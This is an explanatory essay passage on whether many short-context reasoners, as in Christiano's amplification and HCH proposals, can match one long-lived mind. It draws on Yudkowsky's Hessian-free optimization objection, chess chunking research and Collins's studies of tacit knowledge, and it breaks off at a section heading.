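# Building deep understanding across reasoners with short contexts

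## Short-context reasoners, amplification and HCH

Several proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on a very large number of reasoners, each of whom sees a small part of a problem and works on it for a short time. They address a problem with training AI systems by judging their output and rewarding it accordingly, which is that no single person can judge work too complex for one person to follow. A large enough organisation of people could perhaps judge it. If every job in that organisation were small and explicit, a model could learn the jobs by imitation, and the organisation could grow far larger than any employer could staff. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want), developed the best-known version of this idea in the 2010s.

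The members of such an organisation are short-context reasoners, meaning people or models that each work for one brief episode, see only what someone hands them, and keep nothing afterwards. A reasoner's context is whatever it can read and think in the time it has. A physicist, by contrast, spends years on one subject and builds on concepts that she learned earlier and still remembers. Christiano thinks that enough people who each forget everything after a quarter of an hour might match her, but critics doubt that any number could.

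### A person and her copies

A thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a person who has fifteen minutes and a computer. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but she can't answer a question about a field of physics she has never heard of, because she doesn't have time to learn the field. Now suppose she has a hundred assistants, each a copy of herself with the same fifteen minutes, who run so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought, a non-profit research organisation that ran experiments on schemes of this kind, calls this a one-step amplification. If each assistant also has a hundred assistants, the tree holds 10,101 people, who together put in about 2,500 hours, more than a full working year, while the person at the top still spends only fifteen minutes. A third layer brings the total to some 250,000 hours. These totals don't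 settle whether that many hours, in slices of fifteen minutes, can do what one scholar does in a few thousand connected hours.

Christiano calls the unlimited version HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a machine that answers each question exactly as she would answer it with access to the machine. So she consults a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. A node is a place in the resulting tree where one short-context reasoner works.

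For example, suppose Anna wants to know whether it would be cheaper for her family of two adults and two children to drive from Leeds to Brighton and back or to take the train (the prices here are invented). She asks one helper what the petrol costs for a return trip by car from Leeds to Brighton, at 6 litres per 100 km. She asks another what return rail tickets from Leeds to Brighton cost for two adults and two children. The petrol helper asks two helpers of her own for the distance by road and the price of a litre. They answer 420 km and £1.40, so she calculates that the 840 km return trip takes 50.4 litres and reports £71. The rail helper asks for the adult and child return fares, gets £110 and £55, and reports £330. Anna concludes that driving is cheaper.

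Seven copies of Anna have now worked on the question. The one who looked up the price of petrol did not know that anyone was travelling. Nobody thought of the cost of parking in Brighton, because Anna did not ask about it and nobody else knew what the figures were for.

The tree ended because each question was easier than the one above it. If every copy passed on the question unchanged, no copy would ever answer it, and the definition of HCH would not determine the answer. A version that people could run needs some limit. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each node has a budget of calls to human workers and decides how much of it to give each subquestion. HCH is the case where the budget is unlimited.

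According to *Epistemology of HCH*, people now call this original scheme weak HCH because Christiano later described a stronger one. In weak HCH, a node answers the question it is given and can't be asked a follow-up. Strong HCH lets a node return to the same helpers and pass on pointers to them (short references that another node can follow up). Suppose Anna remembers that they could borrow her brother's car, which uses 9 litres per 100 km. In weak HCH, she must put the whole petrol question to a new helper, who has to find out the distance and the price from scratch. In strong HCH, she can ask the helper who did the sum to redo it with the new figure.

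With human workers, a follow-up question can't go to exactly the same helper, because nobody can store a person's state of mind and resume it later. Ought would instead give the question to a fresh worker, together with the written record of the earlier exchange. Ought handles waiting the same way. Real helpers take time to answer, and a worker who sat thinking in the meantime would get more than her fifteen minutes, so one worker handles the node up to the first subquestion and another takes over when the answer arrives. Strong HCH therefore keeps the rule that reasoners retain nothing, since only the written record persists.

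HCH serves mainly as an ideal of a question-answering system that is faithful to a particular person. An HCH tree could give answers faithful to that person but fail on hard questions, or it could answer hard questions unfaithfully. Doubts about deep understanding are primarily about how hard a question it could answer.

### The training loop

No one can copy Anna, let alone ten thousand times. Christiano's proposal is to train a model to stand in for the copies, and to do so in rounds. Write H for the human and A(n) for the model after n rounds. Then:

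A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

Amplify(H, A(n)) is the human working with many copies of the current model as assistants. She splits up a question, sends the parts to the copies and puts together an answer. This answer is meant to be better than any she or the model could have produced alone, though it takes a lot of time and work. Distill means training one fast model, A(n+1), to reproduce what the slow team does. Copies of A(n+1) become the assistants in the next round, so only the assistants improve from round to round. The process can begin with a useless model, since in the first round the human can ignore her assistants and do the work herself.

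Suppose A(0) answers as H would on her own. Then A(1) answers as H would with one layer of helpers, A(2) as she would with two, and A(n) as she would with n. A tree ten layers deep with a hundred helpers per node has more than 10^20 nodes, too many for anyone to run. Ten rounds of the training loop would produce an assistant that answers as H would with that tree, and in each round H works with only one layer of assistants.

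That sum assumes that every distillation copies its team perfectly, which none will. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, each round gains ability in amplification and loses some of it in distillation, so the new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the team that trained it. Distill combines imitation with training by reward. According to the FAQ, imitation gets the new model started, while most of the assurance that it stays aligned comes from the reward training, in which the amplified team asks the model why it acted as it did.

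The loop has a precedent in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. A search procedure used a neural network's first guesses to look ahead and find better moves than the network would have picked alone, and training then taught the network to pick those moves without the search. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas only H and her helpers can judge whether the loop has produced a good answer about supersymmetry.

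In its first experiments with the loop, OpenAI amplified an algorithmic training signal rather than a human, because it judged tasks beyond human scale too hard for a prototype and expected a real person to introduce complications. Such experiments can test whether the training works, but not whether a person can usefully break up a hard question, since no person has to do so.

### Why the episodes are short

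The main reason for using short contexts is that short samples of human work are much faster to collect as training data. A thousand people who each work 2,000 hours a year can produce twelve million ten-minute samples in that year. In ten years, the same people can produce only a thousand ten-year samples, which is very few for imitation learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the scheme, reports the same reason in a text published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that Christiano's simulated people could run only for a day, because month-long runs would yield too few labelled cases. Christiano's replies appear in the same text, and he does not dispute the point where it comes up.

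Ought also uses narrow contexts because training a model to deliberate requires data on deliberation. The only concrete way Ought knows to get this data is to have people take explicit steps in narrow contexts and record the steps. When a person thinks about something for a year, most of that thinking can't be recorded.

A model trained to imitate ten-minute episodes of a person's thinking may not reproduce ten years of thought if it is simply run for longer. Someone who has spent years on a problem may be in states of mind that never occur in the first ten minutes, so the training data would contain no examples of them. The longer run would work if long thinking is just short thinking repeated, as long multiplication repeats small steps that anyone can learn on small numbers. But in that case, a chain or tree of brief episodes should be able to do the same work. Both approaches therefore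 depend on whether long thinking can be broken into short pieces.

An episode lasts ten minutes in some of Ought's experiments, fifteen in its thought experiment, and a day in Yudkowsky's account. The difference matters because a bright newcomer can learn a fair amount of algebra in a day but next to none in ten minutes.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The construction depends on being able to break hard problems into small ones. Ought calls this idea factored cognition, and asks whether people can solve difficult problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture. In its strongest form, the factored cognition hypothesis is that any cognitive task (any task whose result is information, such as an answer or a proof) can be split recursively into self-contained subtasks of about ten minutes each. A weaker form covers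 only most tasks, or only those that matter in supervising an AI system.

A subtask is self-contained if someone who has never seen the task it came from can do it. Ordinary division of labour requires much less. An engineer who designs a car's brakes has seen the drawings of the car and can ask a colleague what it weighs. The person at a node lacks this background and can't go and ask for it. If Anna had asked "What would our tickets cost?", her helper would not have known who was travelling, where they were going, or whether they meant to come back. The question must therefore contain, or give access to, everything that bears on the answer, including the meaning of any term that the person at the next node might not know.

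Arithmetic problems are easy to split into self-contained questions. In one of Ought's examples, a worker computing 351 × 5019 can ask a helper for 300 × 5019, and the helper needs to know nothing else. But a mathematician who wants help with a step in the middle of a proof may have to write out definitions that took her a year to find natural, and her helper then has ten minutes to absorb and use them.

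The answer must also be self-contained, since the person who receives it has not seen the work behind it. The person who splits the problem is a short-context reasoner too, so she has to find a good way to divide a problem she has no time to understand. She can ask a helper how to divide it, but the helper also has only ten minutes.

### What "short context" limits

The phrase "short context" covers limits on reading, thinking and memory, and a reasoner can have one of these limits without the others. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read fewer than 4,000 words in fifteen minutes, with no time left to think about them. A chess problem fits on a postcard but may take a strong player all weekend to solve, so a reasoner can run out of time to think even when there is little to read. A person with severe amnesia may read a long article and think about it all afternoon, then have to start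 over the next morning.

A remedy for one limit may do nothing for another. More time in the afternoon does not help the amnesiac the next day, and a perfect notebook does not help someone with ten minutes for the chess problem, unless the problem can be split into parts that each fit in ten minutes. The remedies also compete. Notes make up for lost memory, but reading them leaves less time to think.

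None of this affects what H knew before the episode began. Every copy of Anna starts with her whole education, and if H is a physicist, so is every node in the tree. The nodes lose only what they learn while working on the task. That loss matters little when the task is to apply what H already knows, but a great deal when it is to master something H never learned.

Language models have the same limits in another form. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, describes a large language model as a device that takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out another. The limit on reading is the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The same window largely limits thinking, because a model that reasons before it answers does so by producing text, which must fit in the window with the question and the documents. Memory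 is limited because ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, so each call starts with only those weights and the input. When a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, software around the model has usually stored some text and put it back into the input.

A current model can read a long book in less time than a person needs for the preface, so its limit on reading is much looser than Anna's, but its limit on memory is just as tight. Its weights correspond to her education, and anything the model works out about the book during one call is lost to the next unless it is written to a file.

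## The objection that a new field must be learned by one mind

Christiano once asked Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that a scheme of this kind could not get past. Yudkowsky (2018) answered in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* with a thought experiment about learning mathematics. A clever agent starts out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and in a day it can get as far as understanding algebra. Each copy of the agent exists for only one day in total, across all its sessions. Yudkowsky asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

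Yudkowsky doesn't count it as success if the agents merely operate a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules) that happens to be running an artificial general intelligence. Someone can follow the rules perfectly without knowing what the machine is computing. He compares such agents to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine.

A tree of physicists would already know calculus, but a system meant to go beyond its human will eventually need concepts that no human has. The gap between arithmetic and Hessian-free optimization presumably represents the gap between what humans know and those new concepts. Yudkowsky also understood Christiano to mean that the agents in a realistic version would be less intelligent than the average person. He is not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

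### Why Hessian-free optimization

To train a neural network is to adjust its weights until its errors are small. The usual method, gradient descent, finds the small change in the weights that reduces the error fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Martens (2010), in the slides for his talk *Deep Learning via Hessian-free Optimization*, reported that this slows to a crawl in networks with many layers. Hessian-free optimization also takes account of curvature, meaning how the slope itself changes as the weights change. The full record of curvature is a table called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. As Vinyals and Povey (2011) note in *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning*, the method never constructs this table. It needs only the product of the table H with one direction v at a time, and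 two gradients are enough to approximate that:

Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w)) / ε

Here w is the weights, g is the gradient and ε is a small number. According to Kiros (2013), in *Training Neural Networks with Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization*, such a product takes about as long to compute as a gradient, and the conjugate gradient procedure builds each update from a series of these products. In the paper with the same title as the talk, Martens used the method on deep auto-encoders, networks that learn to compress their input and restore it. He got better results than earlier researchers had on the same tasks, without a preliminary round of training, called pre-training.

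A person who doesn't know calculus can picture gradient descent as feeling one's way down a hill in the dark, and Yudkowsky grants that acceleration gives some idea of a second derivative. But he knows of no everyday picture of Hessian-free optimization that would let such a person use it in an engineering design. The method multiplies by a table of second derivatives without ever writing the table out, and nothing in ordinary life resembles that. Even if a good metaphor existed, he thinks someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. He admits that the example was already a little out of date, because people had stopped using the method.

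### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky asks a question and does not set out a proof, but the argument behind the question seems to be this:

1. The task needs a concept that no reasoner has at the start.
2. Acquiring that concept takes longer than one episode.
3. A reasoner who has got part of the way cannot hand over what she has acquired in a form that her successor can absorb within an episode.
4. So no reasoner ever has the concept.
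5. If nobody in a group has the concept, the group can do the task only by executing a program that nobody in it understands.
6. So the group either fails or executes such a program blindly.

Lines 4 and 6 follow from the others, so anyone who expects the agents to succeed while understanding what they are doing must reject line 1, 2, 3 or 5.

The simplest response to the objection is to make the episodes longer, which would make premise 2 false. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this. He believes a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things", so he objects to the one-day limit and not to the use of copies. But longer episodes would mean fewer samples to train on.

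People who trust notes, or a shared library of written concepts, reject premise 3. On their view, the first agents could spend their day on algebra and leave behind a good textbook. Later agents might improve the book until a beginner could finish it by lunch and spend the afternoon on functions and slopes. Something like this has happened in schools, where pupils now learn in a few terms what took seventeenth-century mathematicians decades to work out. But a textbook that gets a beginner from arithmetic to the Hessian by lunch may not be possible, however many agents work on it.

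If a model were trained on what earlier rounds worked out, premise 1 would no longer hold for the later rounds. An agent whose weights already hold algebra can begin where the previous agent stopped, without reading a textbook.

Pointers and workspaces (stored records of what each node asked and found) are mainly a way to reject premise 5. Someone would understand each step and have a reason for taking it, even though nobody would hold the whole concept. In the comments under Yudkowsky's text, one defender of amplification suggests that a group could handle a theory defined by two constraints even if one person knew only the first and another only the second. The critic in that exchange doubts that people could do much with knowledge held this way unless they acted as "human transistors", each applying a fixed rule to whatever signal came in.

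One could also accept the conclusion and let the group run a program that none of its members understands. The resulting system might be very capable, but Yudkowsky calls such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and expects its members' good intentions to have no influence on what it does.

### Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky imagines a neural network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after a hundred steps, then runs it on from there, and so on. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point, this training only gets to that point sooner. In one reply, Christiano agrees that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He doesn't think this is a strong objection, because he expects people, "even humans who only have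 a short period of time", to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

The ceiling Christiano concedes is high, because a clever beginner with unlimited time could presumably learn calculus and then invent Hessian-free optimization. Yudkowsky had asked whether beginners with a day each could get anywhere near that ceiling, and Christiano says what he expects but gives no argument for it. He also requires less of the system than Yudkowsky does, since it could answer important questions well enough without ever inventing the method.

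Yudkowsky writes that he is not sure how to continue if Christiano simply finds it obvious that the agents would succeed. Christiano replies that they could run the experiment, though not on the Hessian-free case itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thinks other tasks are within reach, including some that look harder to him, but he wants to know beforehand what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He later describes their dispute as one about how decomposable cognitive work is, and hopes to settle it by finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differ and testing them. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his newsletter on alignment research, had a weak intuition that many important tasks do not decompose easily. He was also optimistic that experiments would show whether he was right.

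In the comments, a supporter of the scheme predicted that people with moderate training could probably learn to break up a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors. Good demonstrations of this, the supporter added, would probably arrive within one or two years. Two years later a reader asked whether they had. "I think not," the supporter answered, adding that work on some easier physics questions was making reasonable progress, though much more slowly than hoped. The supporter attributed most of the delay to people, institutions and the difficulty of getting things done. That may be right, since nobody had reported a serious attempt at the Hessian-free task that failed, but the experiments meant to settle the question had not yet done so.

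### How long an episode has to be

In a more useful exchange in the same comments on Yudkowsky's text, a critic thought that working out how to run a human mind on a computer would take a competent scientist at least a year of reasoning. The scheme's defender asked whether 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist who thought for a year. The critic said he would be surprised if they could not. But he doubted that even ten million scientists with ten minutes each, more than 800 working years in total, could match a single scientist with a week, unless they acted as human transistors.

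His reason depends on how much of an episode each scientist must spend understanding what others have already found before starting new work. He guessed that this would take a day or two out of a week. If it takes two days out of five, three are left for new work, and about eighty scientists in a row would do as much new work as one scientist does in a year. If it takes longer than the episode, no one ever starts new work, however many scientists are added. Another commenter feared that this would happen even with a week, because a scientist working on a creative problem might need the whole week to digest the earlier work, and so would the next one.

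Yudkowsky's agents have a day, which is between the lengths the critic accepted and rejected. Whether his premises hold therefore depends on how fast a beginner can learn what is already known, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

### Four claims in one objection

People who say that a subject needs a single mind may mean that there is too much to read, that it takes too long to learn, that nobody can write down what the expert knows, or that the steps of the work have to be done in order.

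Suppose a barrister receives 40,000 pages of emails the day before a trial. She can't read them all in time, but each page is easy to understand. A hundred assistants reading a page a minute would finish in under seven hours. They might miss a connection between two emails that went to different assistants, but none of them would have to learn anything new. The Hessian-free challenge has little to do with the amount of reading, because the method fits in a conference paper.

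A student can read the axioms of group theory, a branch of algebra, in a minute, but may need weeks of exercises before she can use them in her own proof. This difficulty fits Yudkowsky's example best. The definition of the Hessian takes one line, but an agent who started learning algebra this morning can do nothing with it. The defender in the comments thinks a group of short-lived reasoners can handle any subject that people can formalise, because they can easily divide formal statements among themselves. On this view, intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions that formal reasoning would also reach. That seems plausible for using or checking a method that someone has already written down. But inventing one requires choosing which formal steps to take, and there are far too many to try them all.

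A baker may know by touch when her dough is ready and be unable to tell an apprentice what she feels. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Among the problems that might make it fail, he listed parts of cognition that are too big to learn safely from a human and that nobody can safely decompose. One reader brought up the creative insight that arrives after hours or years of thought. The person who has it usually can't say what her mind was doing in the meantime, so she can't turn that work into questions for helpers. A group could perhaps replace the insight with a brute-force search, as the defender under Yudkowsky's text suggests. But a search that powerful may find a bad solution that looks good to whoever is judging it, so the group would need a very reliable way to tell good solutions from bad.

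In a treasure hunt, each clue gives the location of the next, so a thousand players are no faster than one. But anyone who has the latest clue can take over at any point. Having to do the steps in order means the work will take a long time, but it doesn't show that one mind must do all of it. Calculus is harder to take over halfway, because a newcomer who has only the definition of a derivative can't use it without the algebra that came before.

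## What an expert knows and how much of it can be written down

A mathematician gains something from weeks or years of study that her successor can't get just by reading what she wrote. How far notes, a library of concepts or further training could replace one long-lived mind depends on what she gained.

### What a chess master sees

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what separates chess masters from weaker players. He found that masters considered about as many moves as the others, perhaps fewer, but were much better at thinking of the right ones. They could also look at a position for five seconds and rebuild it from memory almost without mistakes.

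In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to recreate it on an empty board. Positions from the middle of real games had 24 to 26 pieces, of which the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. With the pieces on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master's general memory was no better than anyone else's.

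The result came from only three players, and later work has corrected it slightly. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found that experts keep a small but reliable advantage even on random boards, where a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master remembers a position in larger groups of pieces, or chunks. They filmed and timed the players, who placed pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more. The pieces in a burst usually defended each other, stood side by side or had the same colour. In the middle-game positions, the master's first burst averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, castled kings and clusters of pieces of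 one colour. Chase and Simon had expected everyone to remember the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3. They suggested that the master might organise his chunks into larger structures, or work out where some pieces stood from his general knowledge of such positions.

On their account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the content is in long-term memory. If the master wrote "White has castled, usual pawns" on a card, another master could set up that corner of the board from it. A beginner couldn't, because the label refers to a pattern he hasn't learned.

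Short-term memory can't explain everything experts remember. In a later experiment, a chess master who saw several boards one after another learned to reproduce as many as nine of them, with up to 160 pieces placed correctly. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts have a long-term working memory, which lets them store new information in long-term memory quickly and retrieve it when they need it. According to Gobet, who has criticised the theory, it assumes that experts both connect new material to patterns they already know and file it under retrieval structures, which are sets of cues learned in advance. In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson treat reading as a skill that relies on this memory, and hold that experts have it only in their own domain.

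If that is right, how much a short-context reasoner can get from notes depends heavily on what she already knows. A physicist with fifteen minutes could read several pages about a physics experiment and still have all of it in mind when she starts work. Equally clear notes about a field she has never studied would overload her after a few lines.

### How five things become one

*The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, a draft essay, applies the idea of chunks to research. To invent a concept, a person has to hold all its parts in mind at once, and she has room for perhaps four to seven things. A new concept with five parts counts as five things until she learns to think of it as one, which leaves her room to combine it with others. On this hypothesis, nobody can invent an idea with thirty parts until someone finds a way to think of it as having fewer.

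The Hessian-free method shows how this might work. To multiply the Hessian by a direction, a beginner has to keep track of the weights, the gradient, the direction, a small step along it and the gradient at the new point, which leaves her no room to think about what the product is for. Someone who has used the method for a month treats the multiplication as one operation, so she can think about its purpose. The draft reports no experiment testing this, though. It suggests that writing things down raises the limit to about ten items, but states that this number is made up.

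A comment on the draft adds that a new concept is of little use until someone has played with it. The definition of a prime number is easy to understand, but it doesn't show that primes matter. Someone who also knows that every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that very large numbers are hard to factorise, might think of using primes for a digital signature. A note could include those facts with the definition, but the reader would still need time to connect them.

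Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, thinks of learning largely as hiding complexity. An hour spent on a chess position leaves a player with many partial insights that have no short summary. But the question of how good a particular bishop move is may have a three-word answer, which she can use without keeping in mind how she got it. When a subject still feels complicated, Harth thinks the learner hasn't yet found a good way to divide it and will probably forget it. Learning and factored cognition therefore look alike, since both depend on finding subproblems with short solutions. But a node, unlike a student, can't spend months trying bad divisions before it finds a good one.

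Philosophers have argued about whether anyone can learn a fundamentally new concept. Jerry Fodor thought that nobody can learn a concept that adds to what her mind could already express. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) compare this to the way no code written in Python lets Python express something it couldn't express before. They reply that people probably can't gain expressive power in theory, but that their resources are so limited that learning new combinations changes what they can express in practice. The same is true of Yudkowsky's agents, who could in principle write out the Hessian in terms of arithmetic, but the result would be too long for an agent with one day to use.

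*Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011), another reply to Fodor, describes a dancer who has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance. She watches her classmates, gets a rough idea of the sequence, then keeps watching and correcting her mistakes until she has all eight moves in the right order. A relay of people could also work out the sequence if each watched one performance and corrected a written list of the moves left by the person before. But the list is useful only to someone who already knows what "casting off" is, and a person who has just read it will still dance badly.

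### Steps the mind takes out of sight

In *Intuition*, Harth describes a person's abilities as a library of cognitive primitives, an idea he takes from TurnTrout. A primitive is a computation in the brain whose steps the person has no access to. Someone who catches a ball knows where to put her hands, but not how her brain worked out the ball's path. A professional chess player probably has primitives for judging how promising certain positions are. In Harth's view, nearly all thought has hidden steps, so intuition isn't a separate way of thinking. People call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards.

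A person can't delegate half of a primitive. So a tree must either use only the primitives H already has or help its nodes acquire new ones. Harth thinks people usually acquire them through talent and a great many examples, which takes far longer than any episode. He grants that a node will pick up a few, since all learning probably produces some. But there is a large class of primitives that one person would develop over years of thought and that no node could.

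Harth doesn't know how many examples a primitive takes. He mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field but doubts it is literally true. A person who lacks a primitive can sometimes get the same result from smaller ones, as people do when they work out a sum that a mathematician knows by heart. Chase and Simon describe chess skill similarly, as slow deliberate reasoning that practice has turned into fast perception. A tree might therefore be able to replace some primitives with long chains of explicit steps. For arithmetic, the only drawback is that this takes longer. It is much less clear what explicit steps could replace a mathematician's sense of which conjecture is worth trying to prove, or Ramanujan's sense of what form an answer should take.

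### Building a laser from the journals

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, introduced the term tacit knowledge for things that people know but can't put into words. He argued that this happens because people rely on many details while attending to something else. In his view, they can describe what they attend to, but are often unsure or unaware of what they rely on. He also held that a detail loses its meaning when people turn their whole attention to it. For instance, someone who stares at each letter of a sentence soon stops following the sentence. An expert who tries to write down everything she relies on may have the same trouble.

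In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how much this matters among physicists. The TEA laser was a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five laboratories in North America.

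Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using sources that included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff, and one visit was often not enough. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, found that it didn't work, and gave up.

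Some of the gaps in the instructions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always contained enough to prove that it had built the laser, but never enough for anyone else to build one. Other gaps arose because the builders didn't know what mattered. Collins described one in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A physicist who had only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) kept the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode and built one too.

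Instructions could also be too strict. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both sets of electrodes worked well.

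Collins chose this case because it suited his argument, and he admits it is not typical of science. The field was new, so few of the physicists had picked up the relevant skills as students, and the work was experimental. Theoretical physicists in other studies reported learning little outside formal publications, though Collins suspects they don't notice what else they learn. A later article gave better instructions, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

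### What stops people from writing it down

Russian physicists reported in about 1980 that sapphire crystals kept vibrating for an extraordinarily long time once set in motion. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow group that could not repeat the measurement until 1999, after the two groups had visited each other. The crystal hung in a loop of thread that needed grease. A Russian book mentioned pork fat, but no one could put the right amount into words. The visiting Russian sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow physicists also learned from him to use a much shorter thread, and to keep making tiny adjustments for days before accepting a poor result.

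Collins uses this case to distinguish five kinds of tacit knowledge. He was writing about scientists in different laboratories, who differ in training and may be rivals. Copies of one person should have some of the same difficulties and avoid others, though this is an untested inference from how HCH works.

| Kind | Why the instructions lack it | Between copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Copies have no reason to hide anything, but their notes must still be short |
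| Mismatched salience | Expert and newcomer attend to different things, so the newcomer doesn't know what to ask | Less of a problem at first, because both start with the same knowledge |
| Ostensive | Words can't convey it, but pointing or showing can | Still a problem, unless the record can hold pictures or demonstrations |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without realising that it matters | Still a problem |
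| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language | No problem if the original person could do it |

Nobody had written down that the length of the capacitor lead mattered, but once physicists knew it, one sentence was enough to pass it on. Collins expects much unrecognised knowledge to be written down like this as a field matures, and some of it to be built into equipment that users only have to switch on. Short-context reasoners could speed this up by following each other's instructions and reporting where the instructions fail. Collins also proposes that scientists publish how many attempts a result took, and how many it still takes. That would be particularly useful to someone with fifteen minutes, who might otherwise fail once and conclude that the method doesn't work.

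Other knowledge could be written down but would take too long to read. The usual estimate is that a chess master has some 50,000 chunks in long-term memory, and somebody could presumably draw a diagram of each. In one model of chess memory, learning a chunk takes about eight seconds. At that rate, a reader would need about 110 hours to learn them all, and in fifteen minutes she could learn little more than a hundred. To look up only the ones she needs, she would have to recognise them on the board, which is what the master's training allows him to do. A computer could find them for her in chess, where a pattern is a set of pieces on squares, but it would be harder to index the situations in which a certain kind of proof is likely to work.

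Some knowledge may be impossible to write down, but that is less certain. Chase and Simon's master probably couldn't have listed his own chunks, but the two psychologists identified the main types from a videotape. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins separates bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, from collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society. According to a *Call for Papers* on the book, he thinks people can sometimes make a bodily skill explicit by building a machine that has it, such as a robot that rides a bicycle. He considers collective knowledge the hard case. Stephen Turner disagrees, and his *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* offers a social account of understanding that doesn't require knowledge to belong to a group.

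This dispute matters less for HCH than it may seem to, because every copy of H starts with the skills H already has, including those that no one can write down. In the laser paper, Collins gives the example of the letter x in algebra, which people use correctly in many ways that no list of rules covers. Such knowledge is an obstacle only if someone has to acquire it during the project.

Notes and shared libraries are therefore most likely to fail at conveying the judgement that people develop by working through hundreds of cases in a field that H never studied. Even if someone wrote all the cases down, no reader would have time to work through them. Training a model on the cases avoids this problem, since the model can learn from far more of them than a person could read in an episode. But someone must first produce good cases, and in a new field those people won't yet have the judgement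 that the cases are meant to teach.

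## Passing notes along a chain of reasoners

The simplest substitute for one long-lived mind is a series of short-lived ones. Each reads what the last one left, does some work and writes notes for the next. The carried state is the notes, code or other material that one reasoner hands to the next. Orientation time is the part of an episode that a reasoner spends understanding the carried state before doing anything new. The critic who guessed that a scientist would need a day or two of each week for this treated the time as fixed, but notes tend to get longer as a project goes on.

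### When reading fills the turn

Suppose each person has ten minutes and needs the last two for writing. The first person spends half a minute reading the problem, and each turn adds about 125 words to the notes, which is another half-minute of reading for everyone who follows. The second person has seven minutes for new work, the eighth has four, and the sixteenth has none. By then the chain has done one hour of new work, and adding more people would not increase that total.

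The chain can do roughly r²/2g of new work in total, where r is the time each turn has for reading and new work, and g is the reading time that each turn adds. Longer turns therefore help a lot. If each turn lasts twenty minutes, and writing still takes two of them, the chain lasts until the thirty-sixth turn and does more than five hours of new work. If the notes grew only in proportion to the new work, the chain would slow down but never quite stop, and the total new work would still have a limit.

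Someone can rescue the chain by shortening the notes. The twelfth person has two minutes left after reading, plus two for writing. If she spends all four cutting the notes to one minute's reading, the thirteenth has seven minutes for new work. But she has to decide what matters in a project she has known for six minutes. And shortening the notes can't help if the next person needs eight minutes' worth of them.

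### Ought's relay

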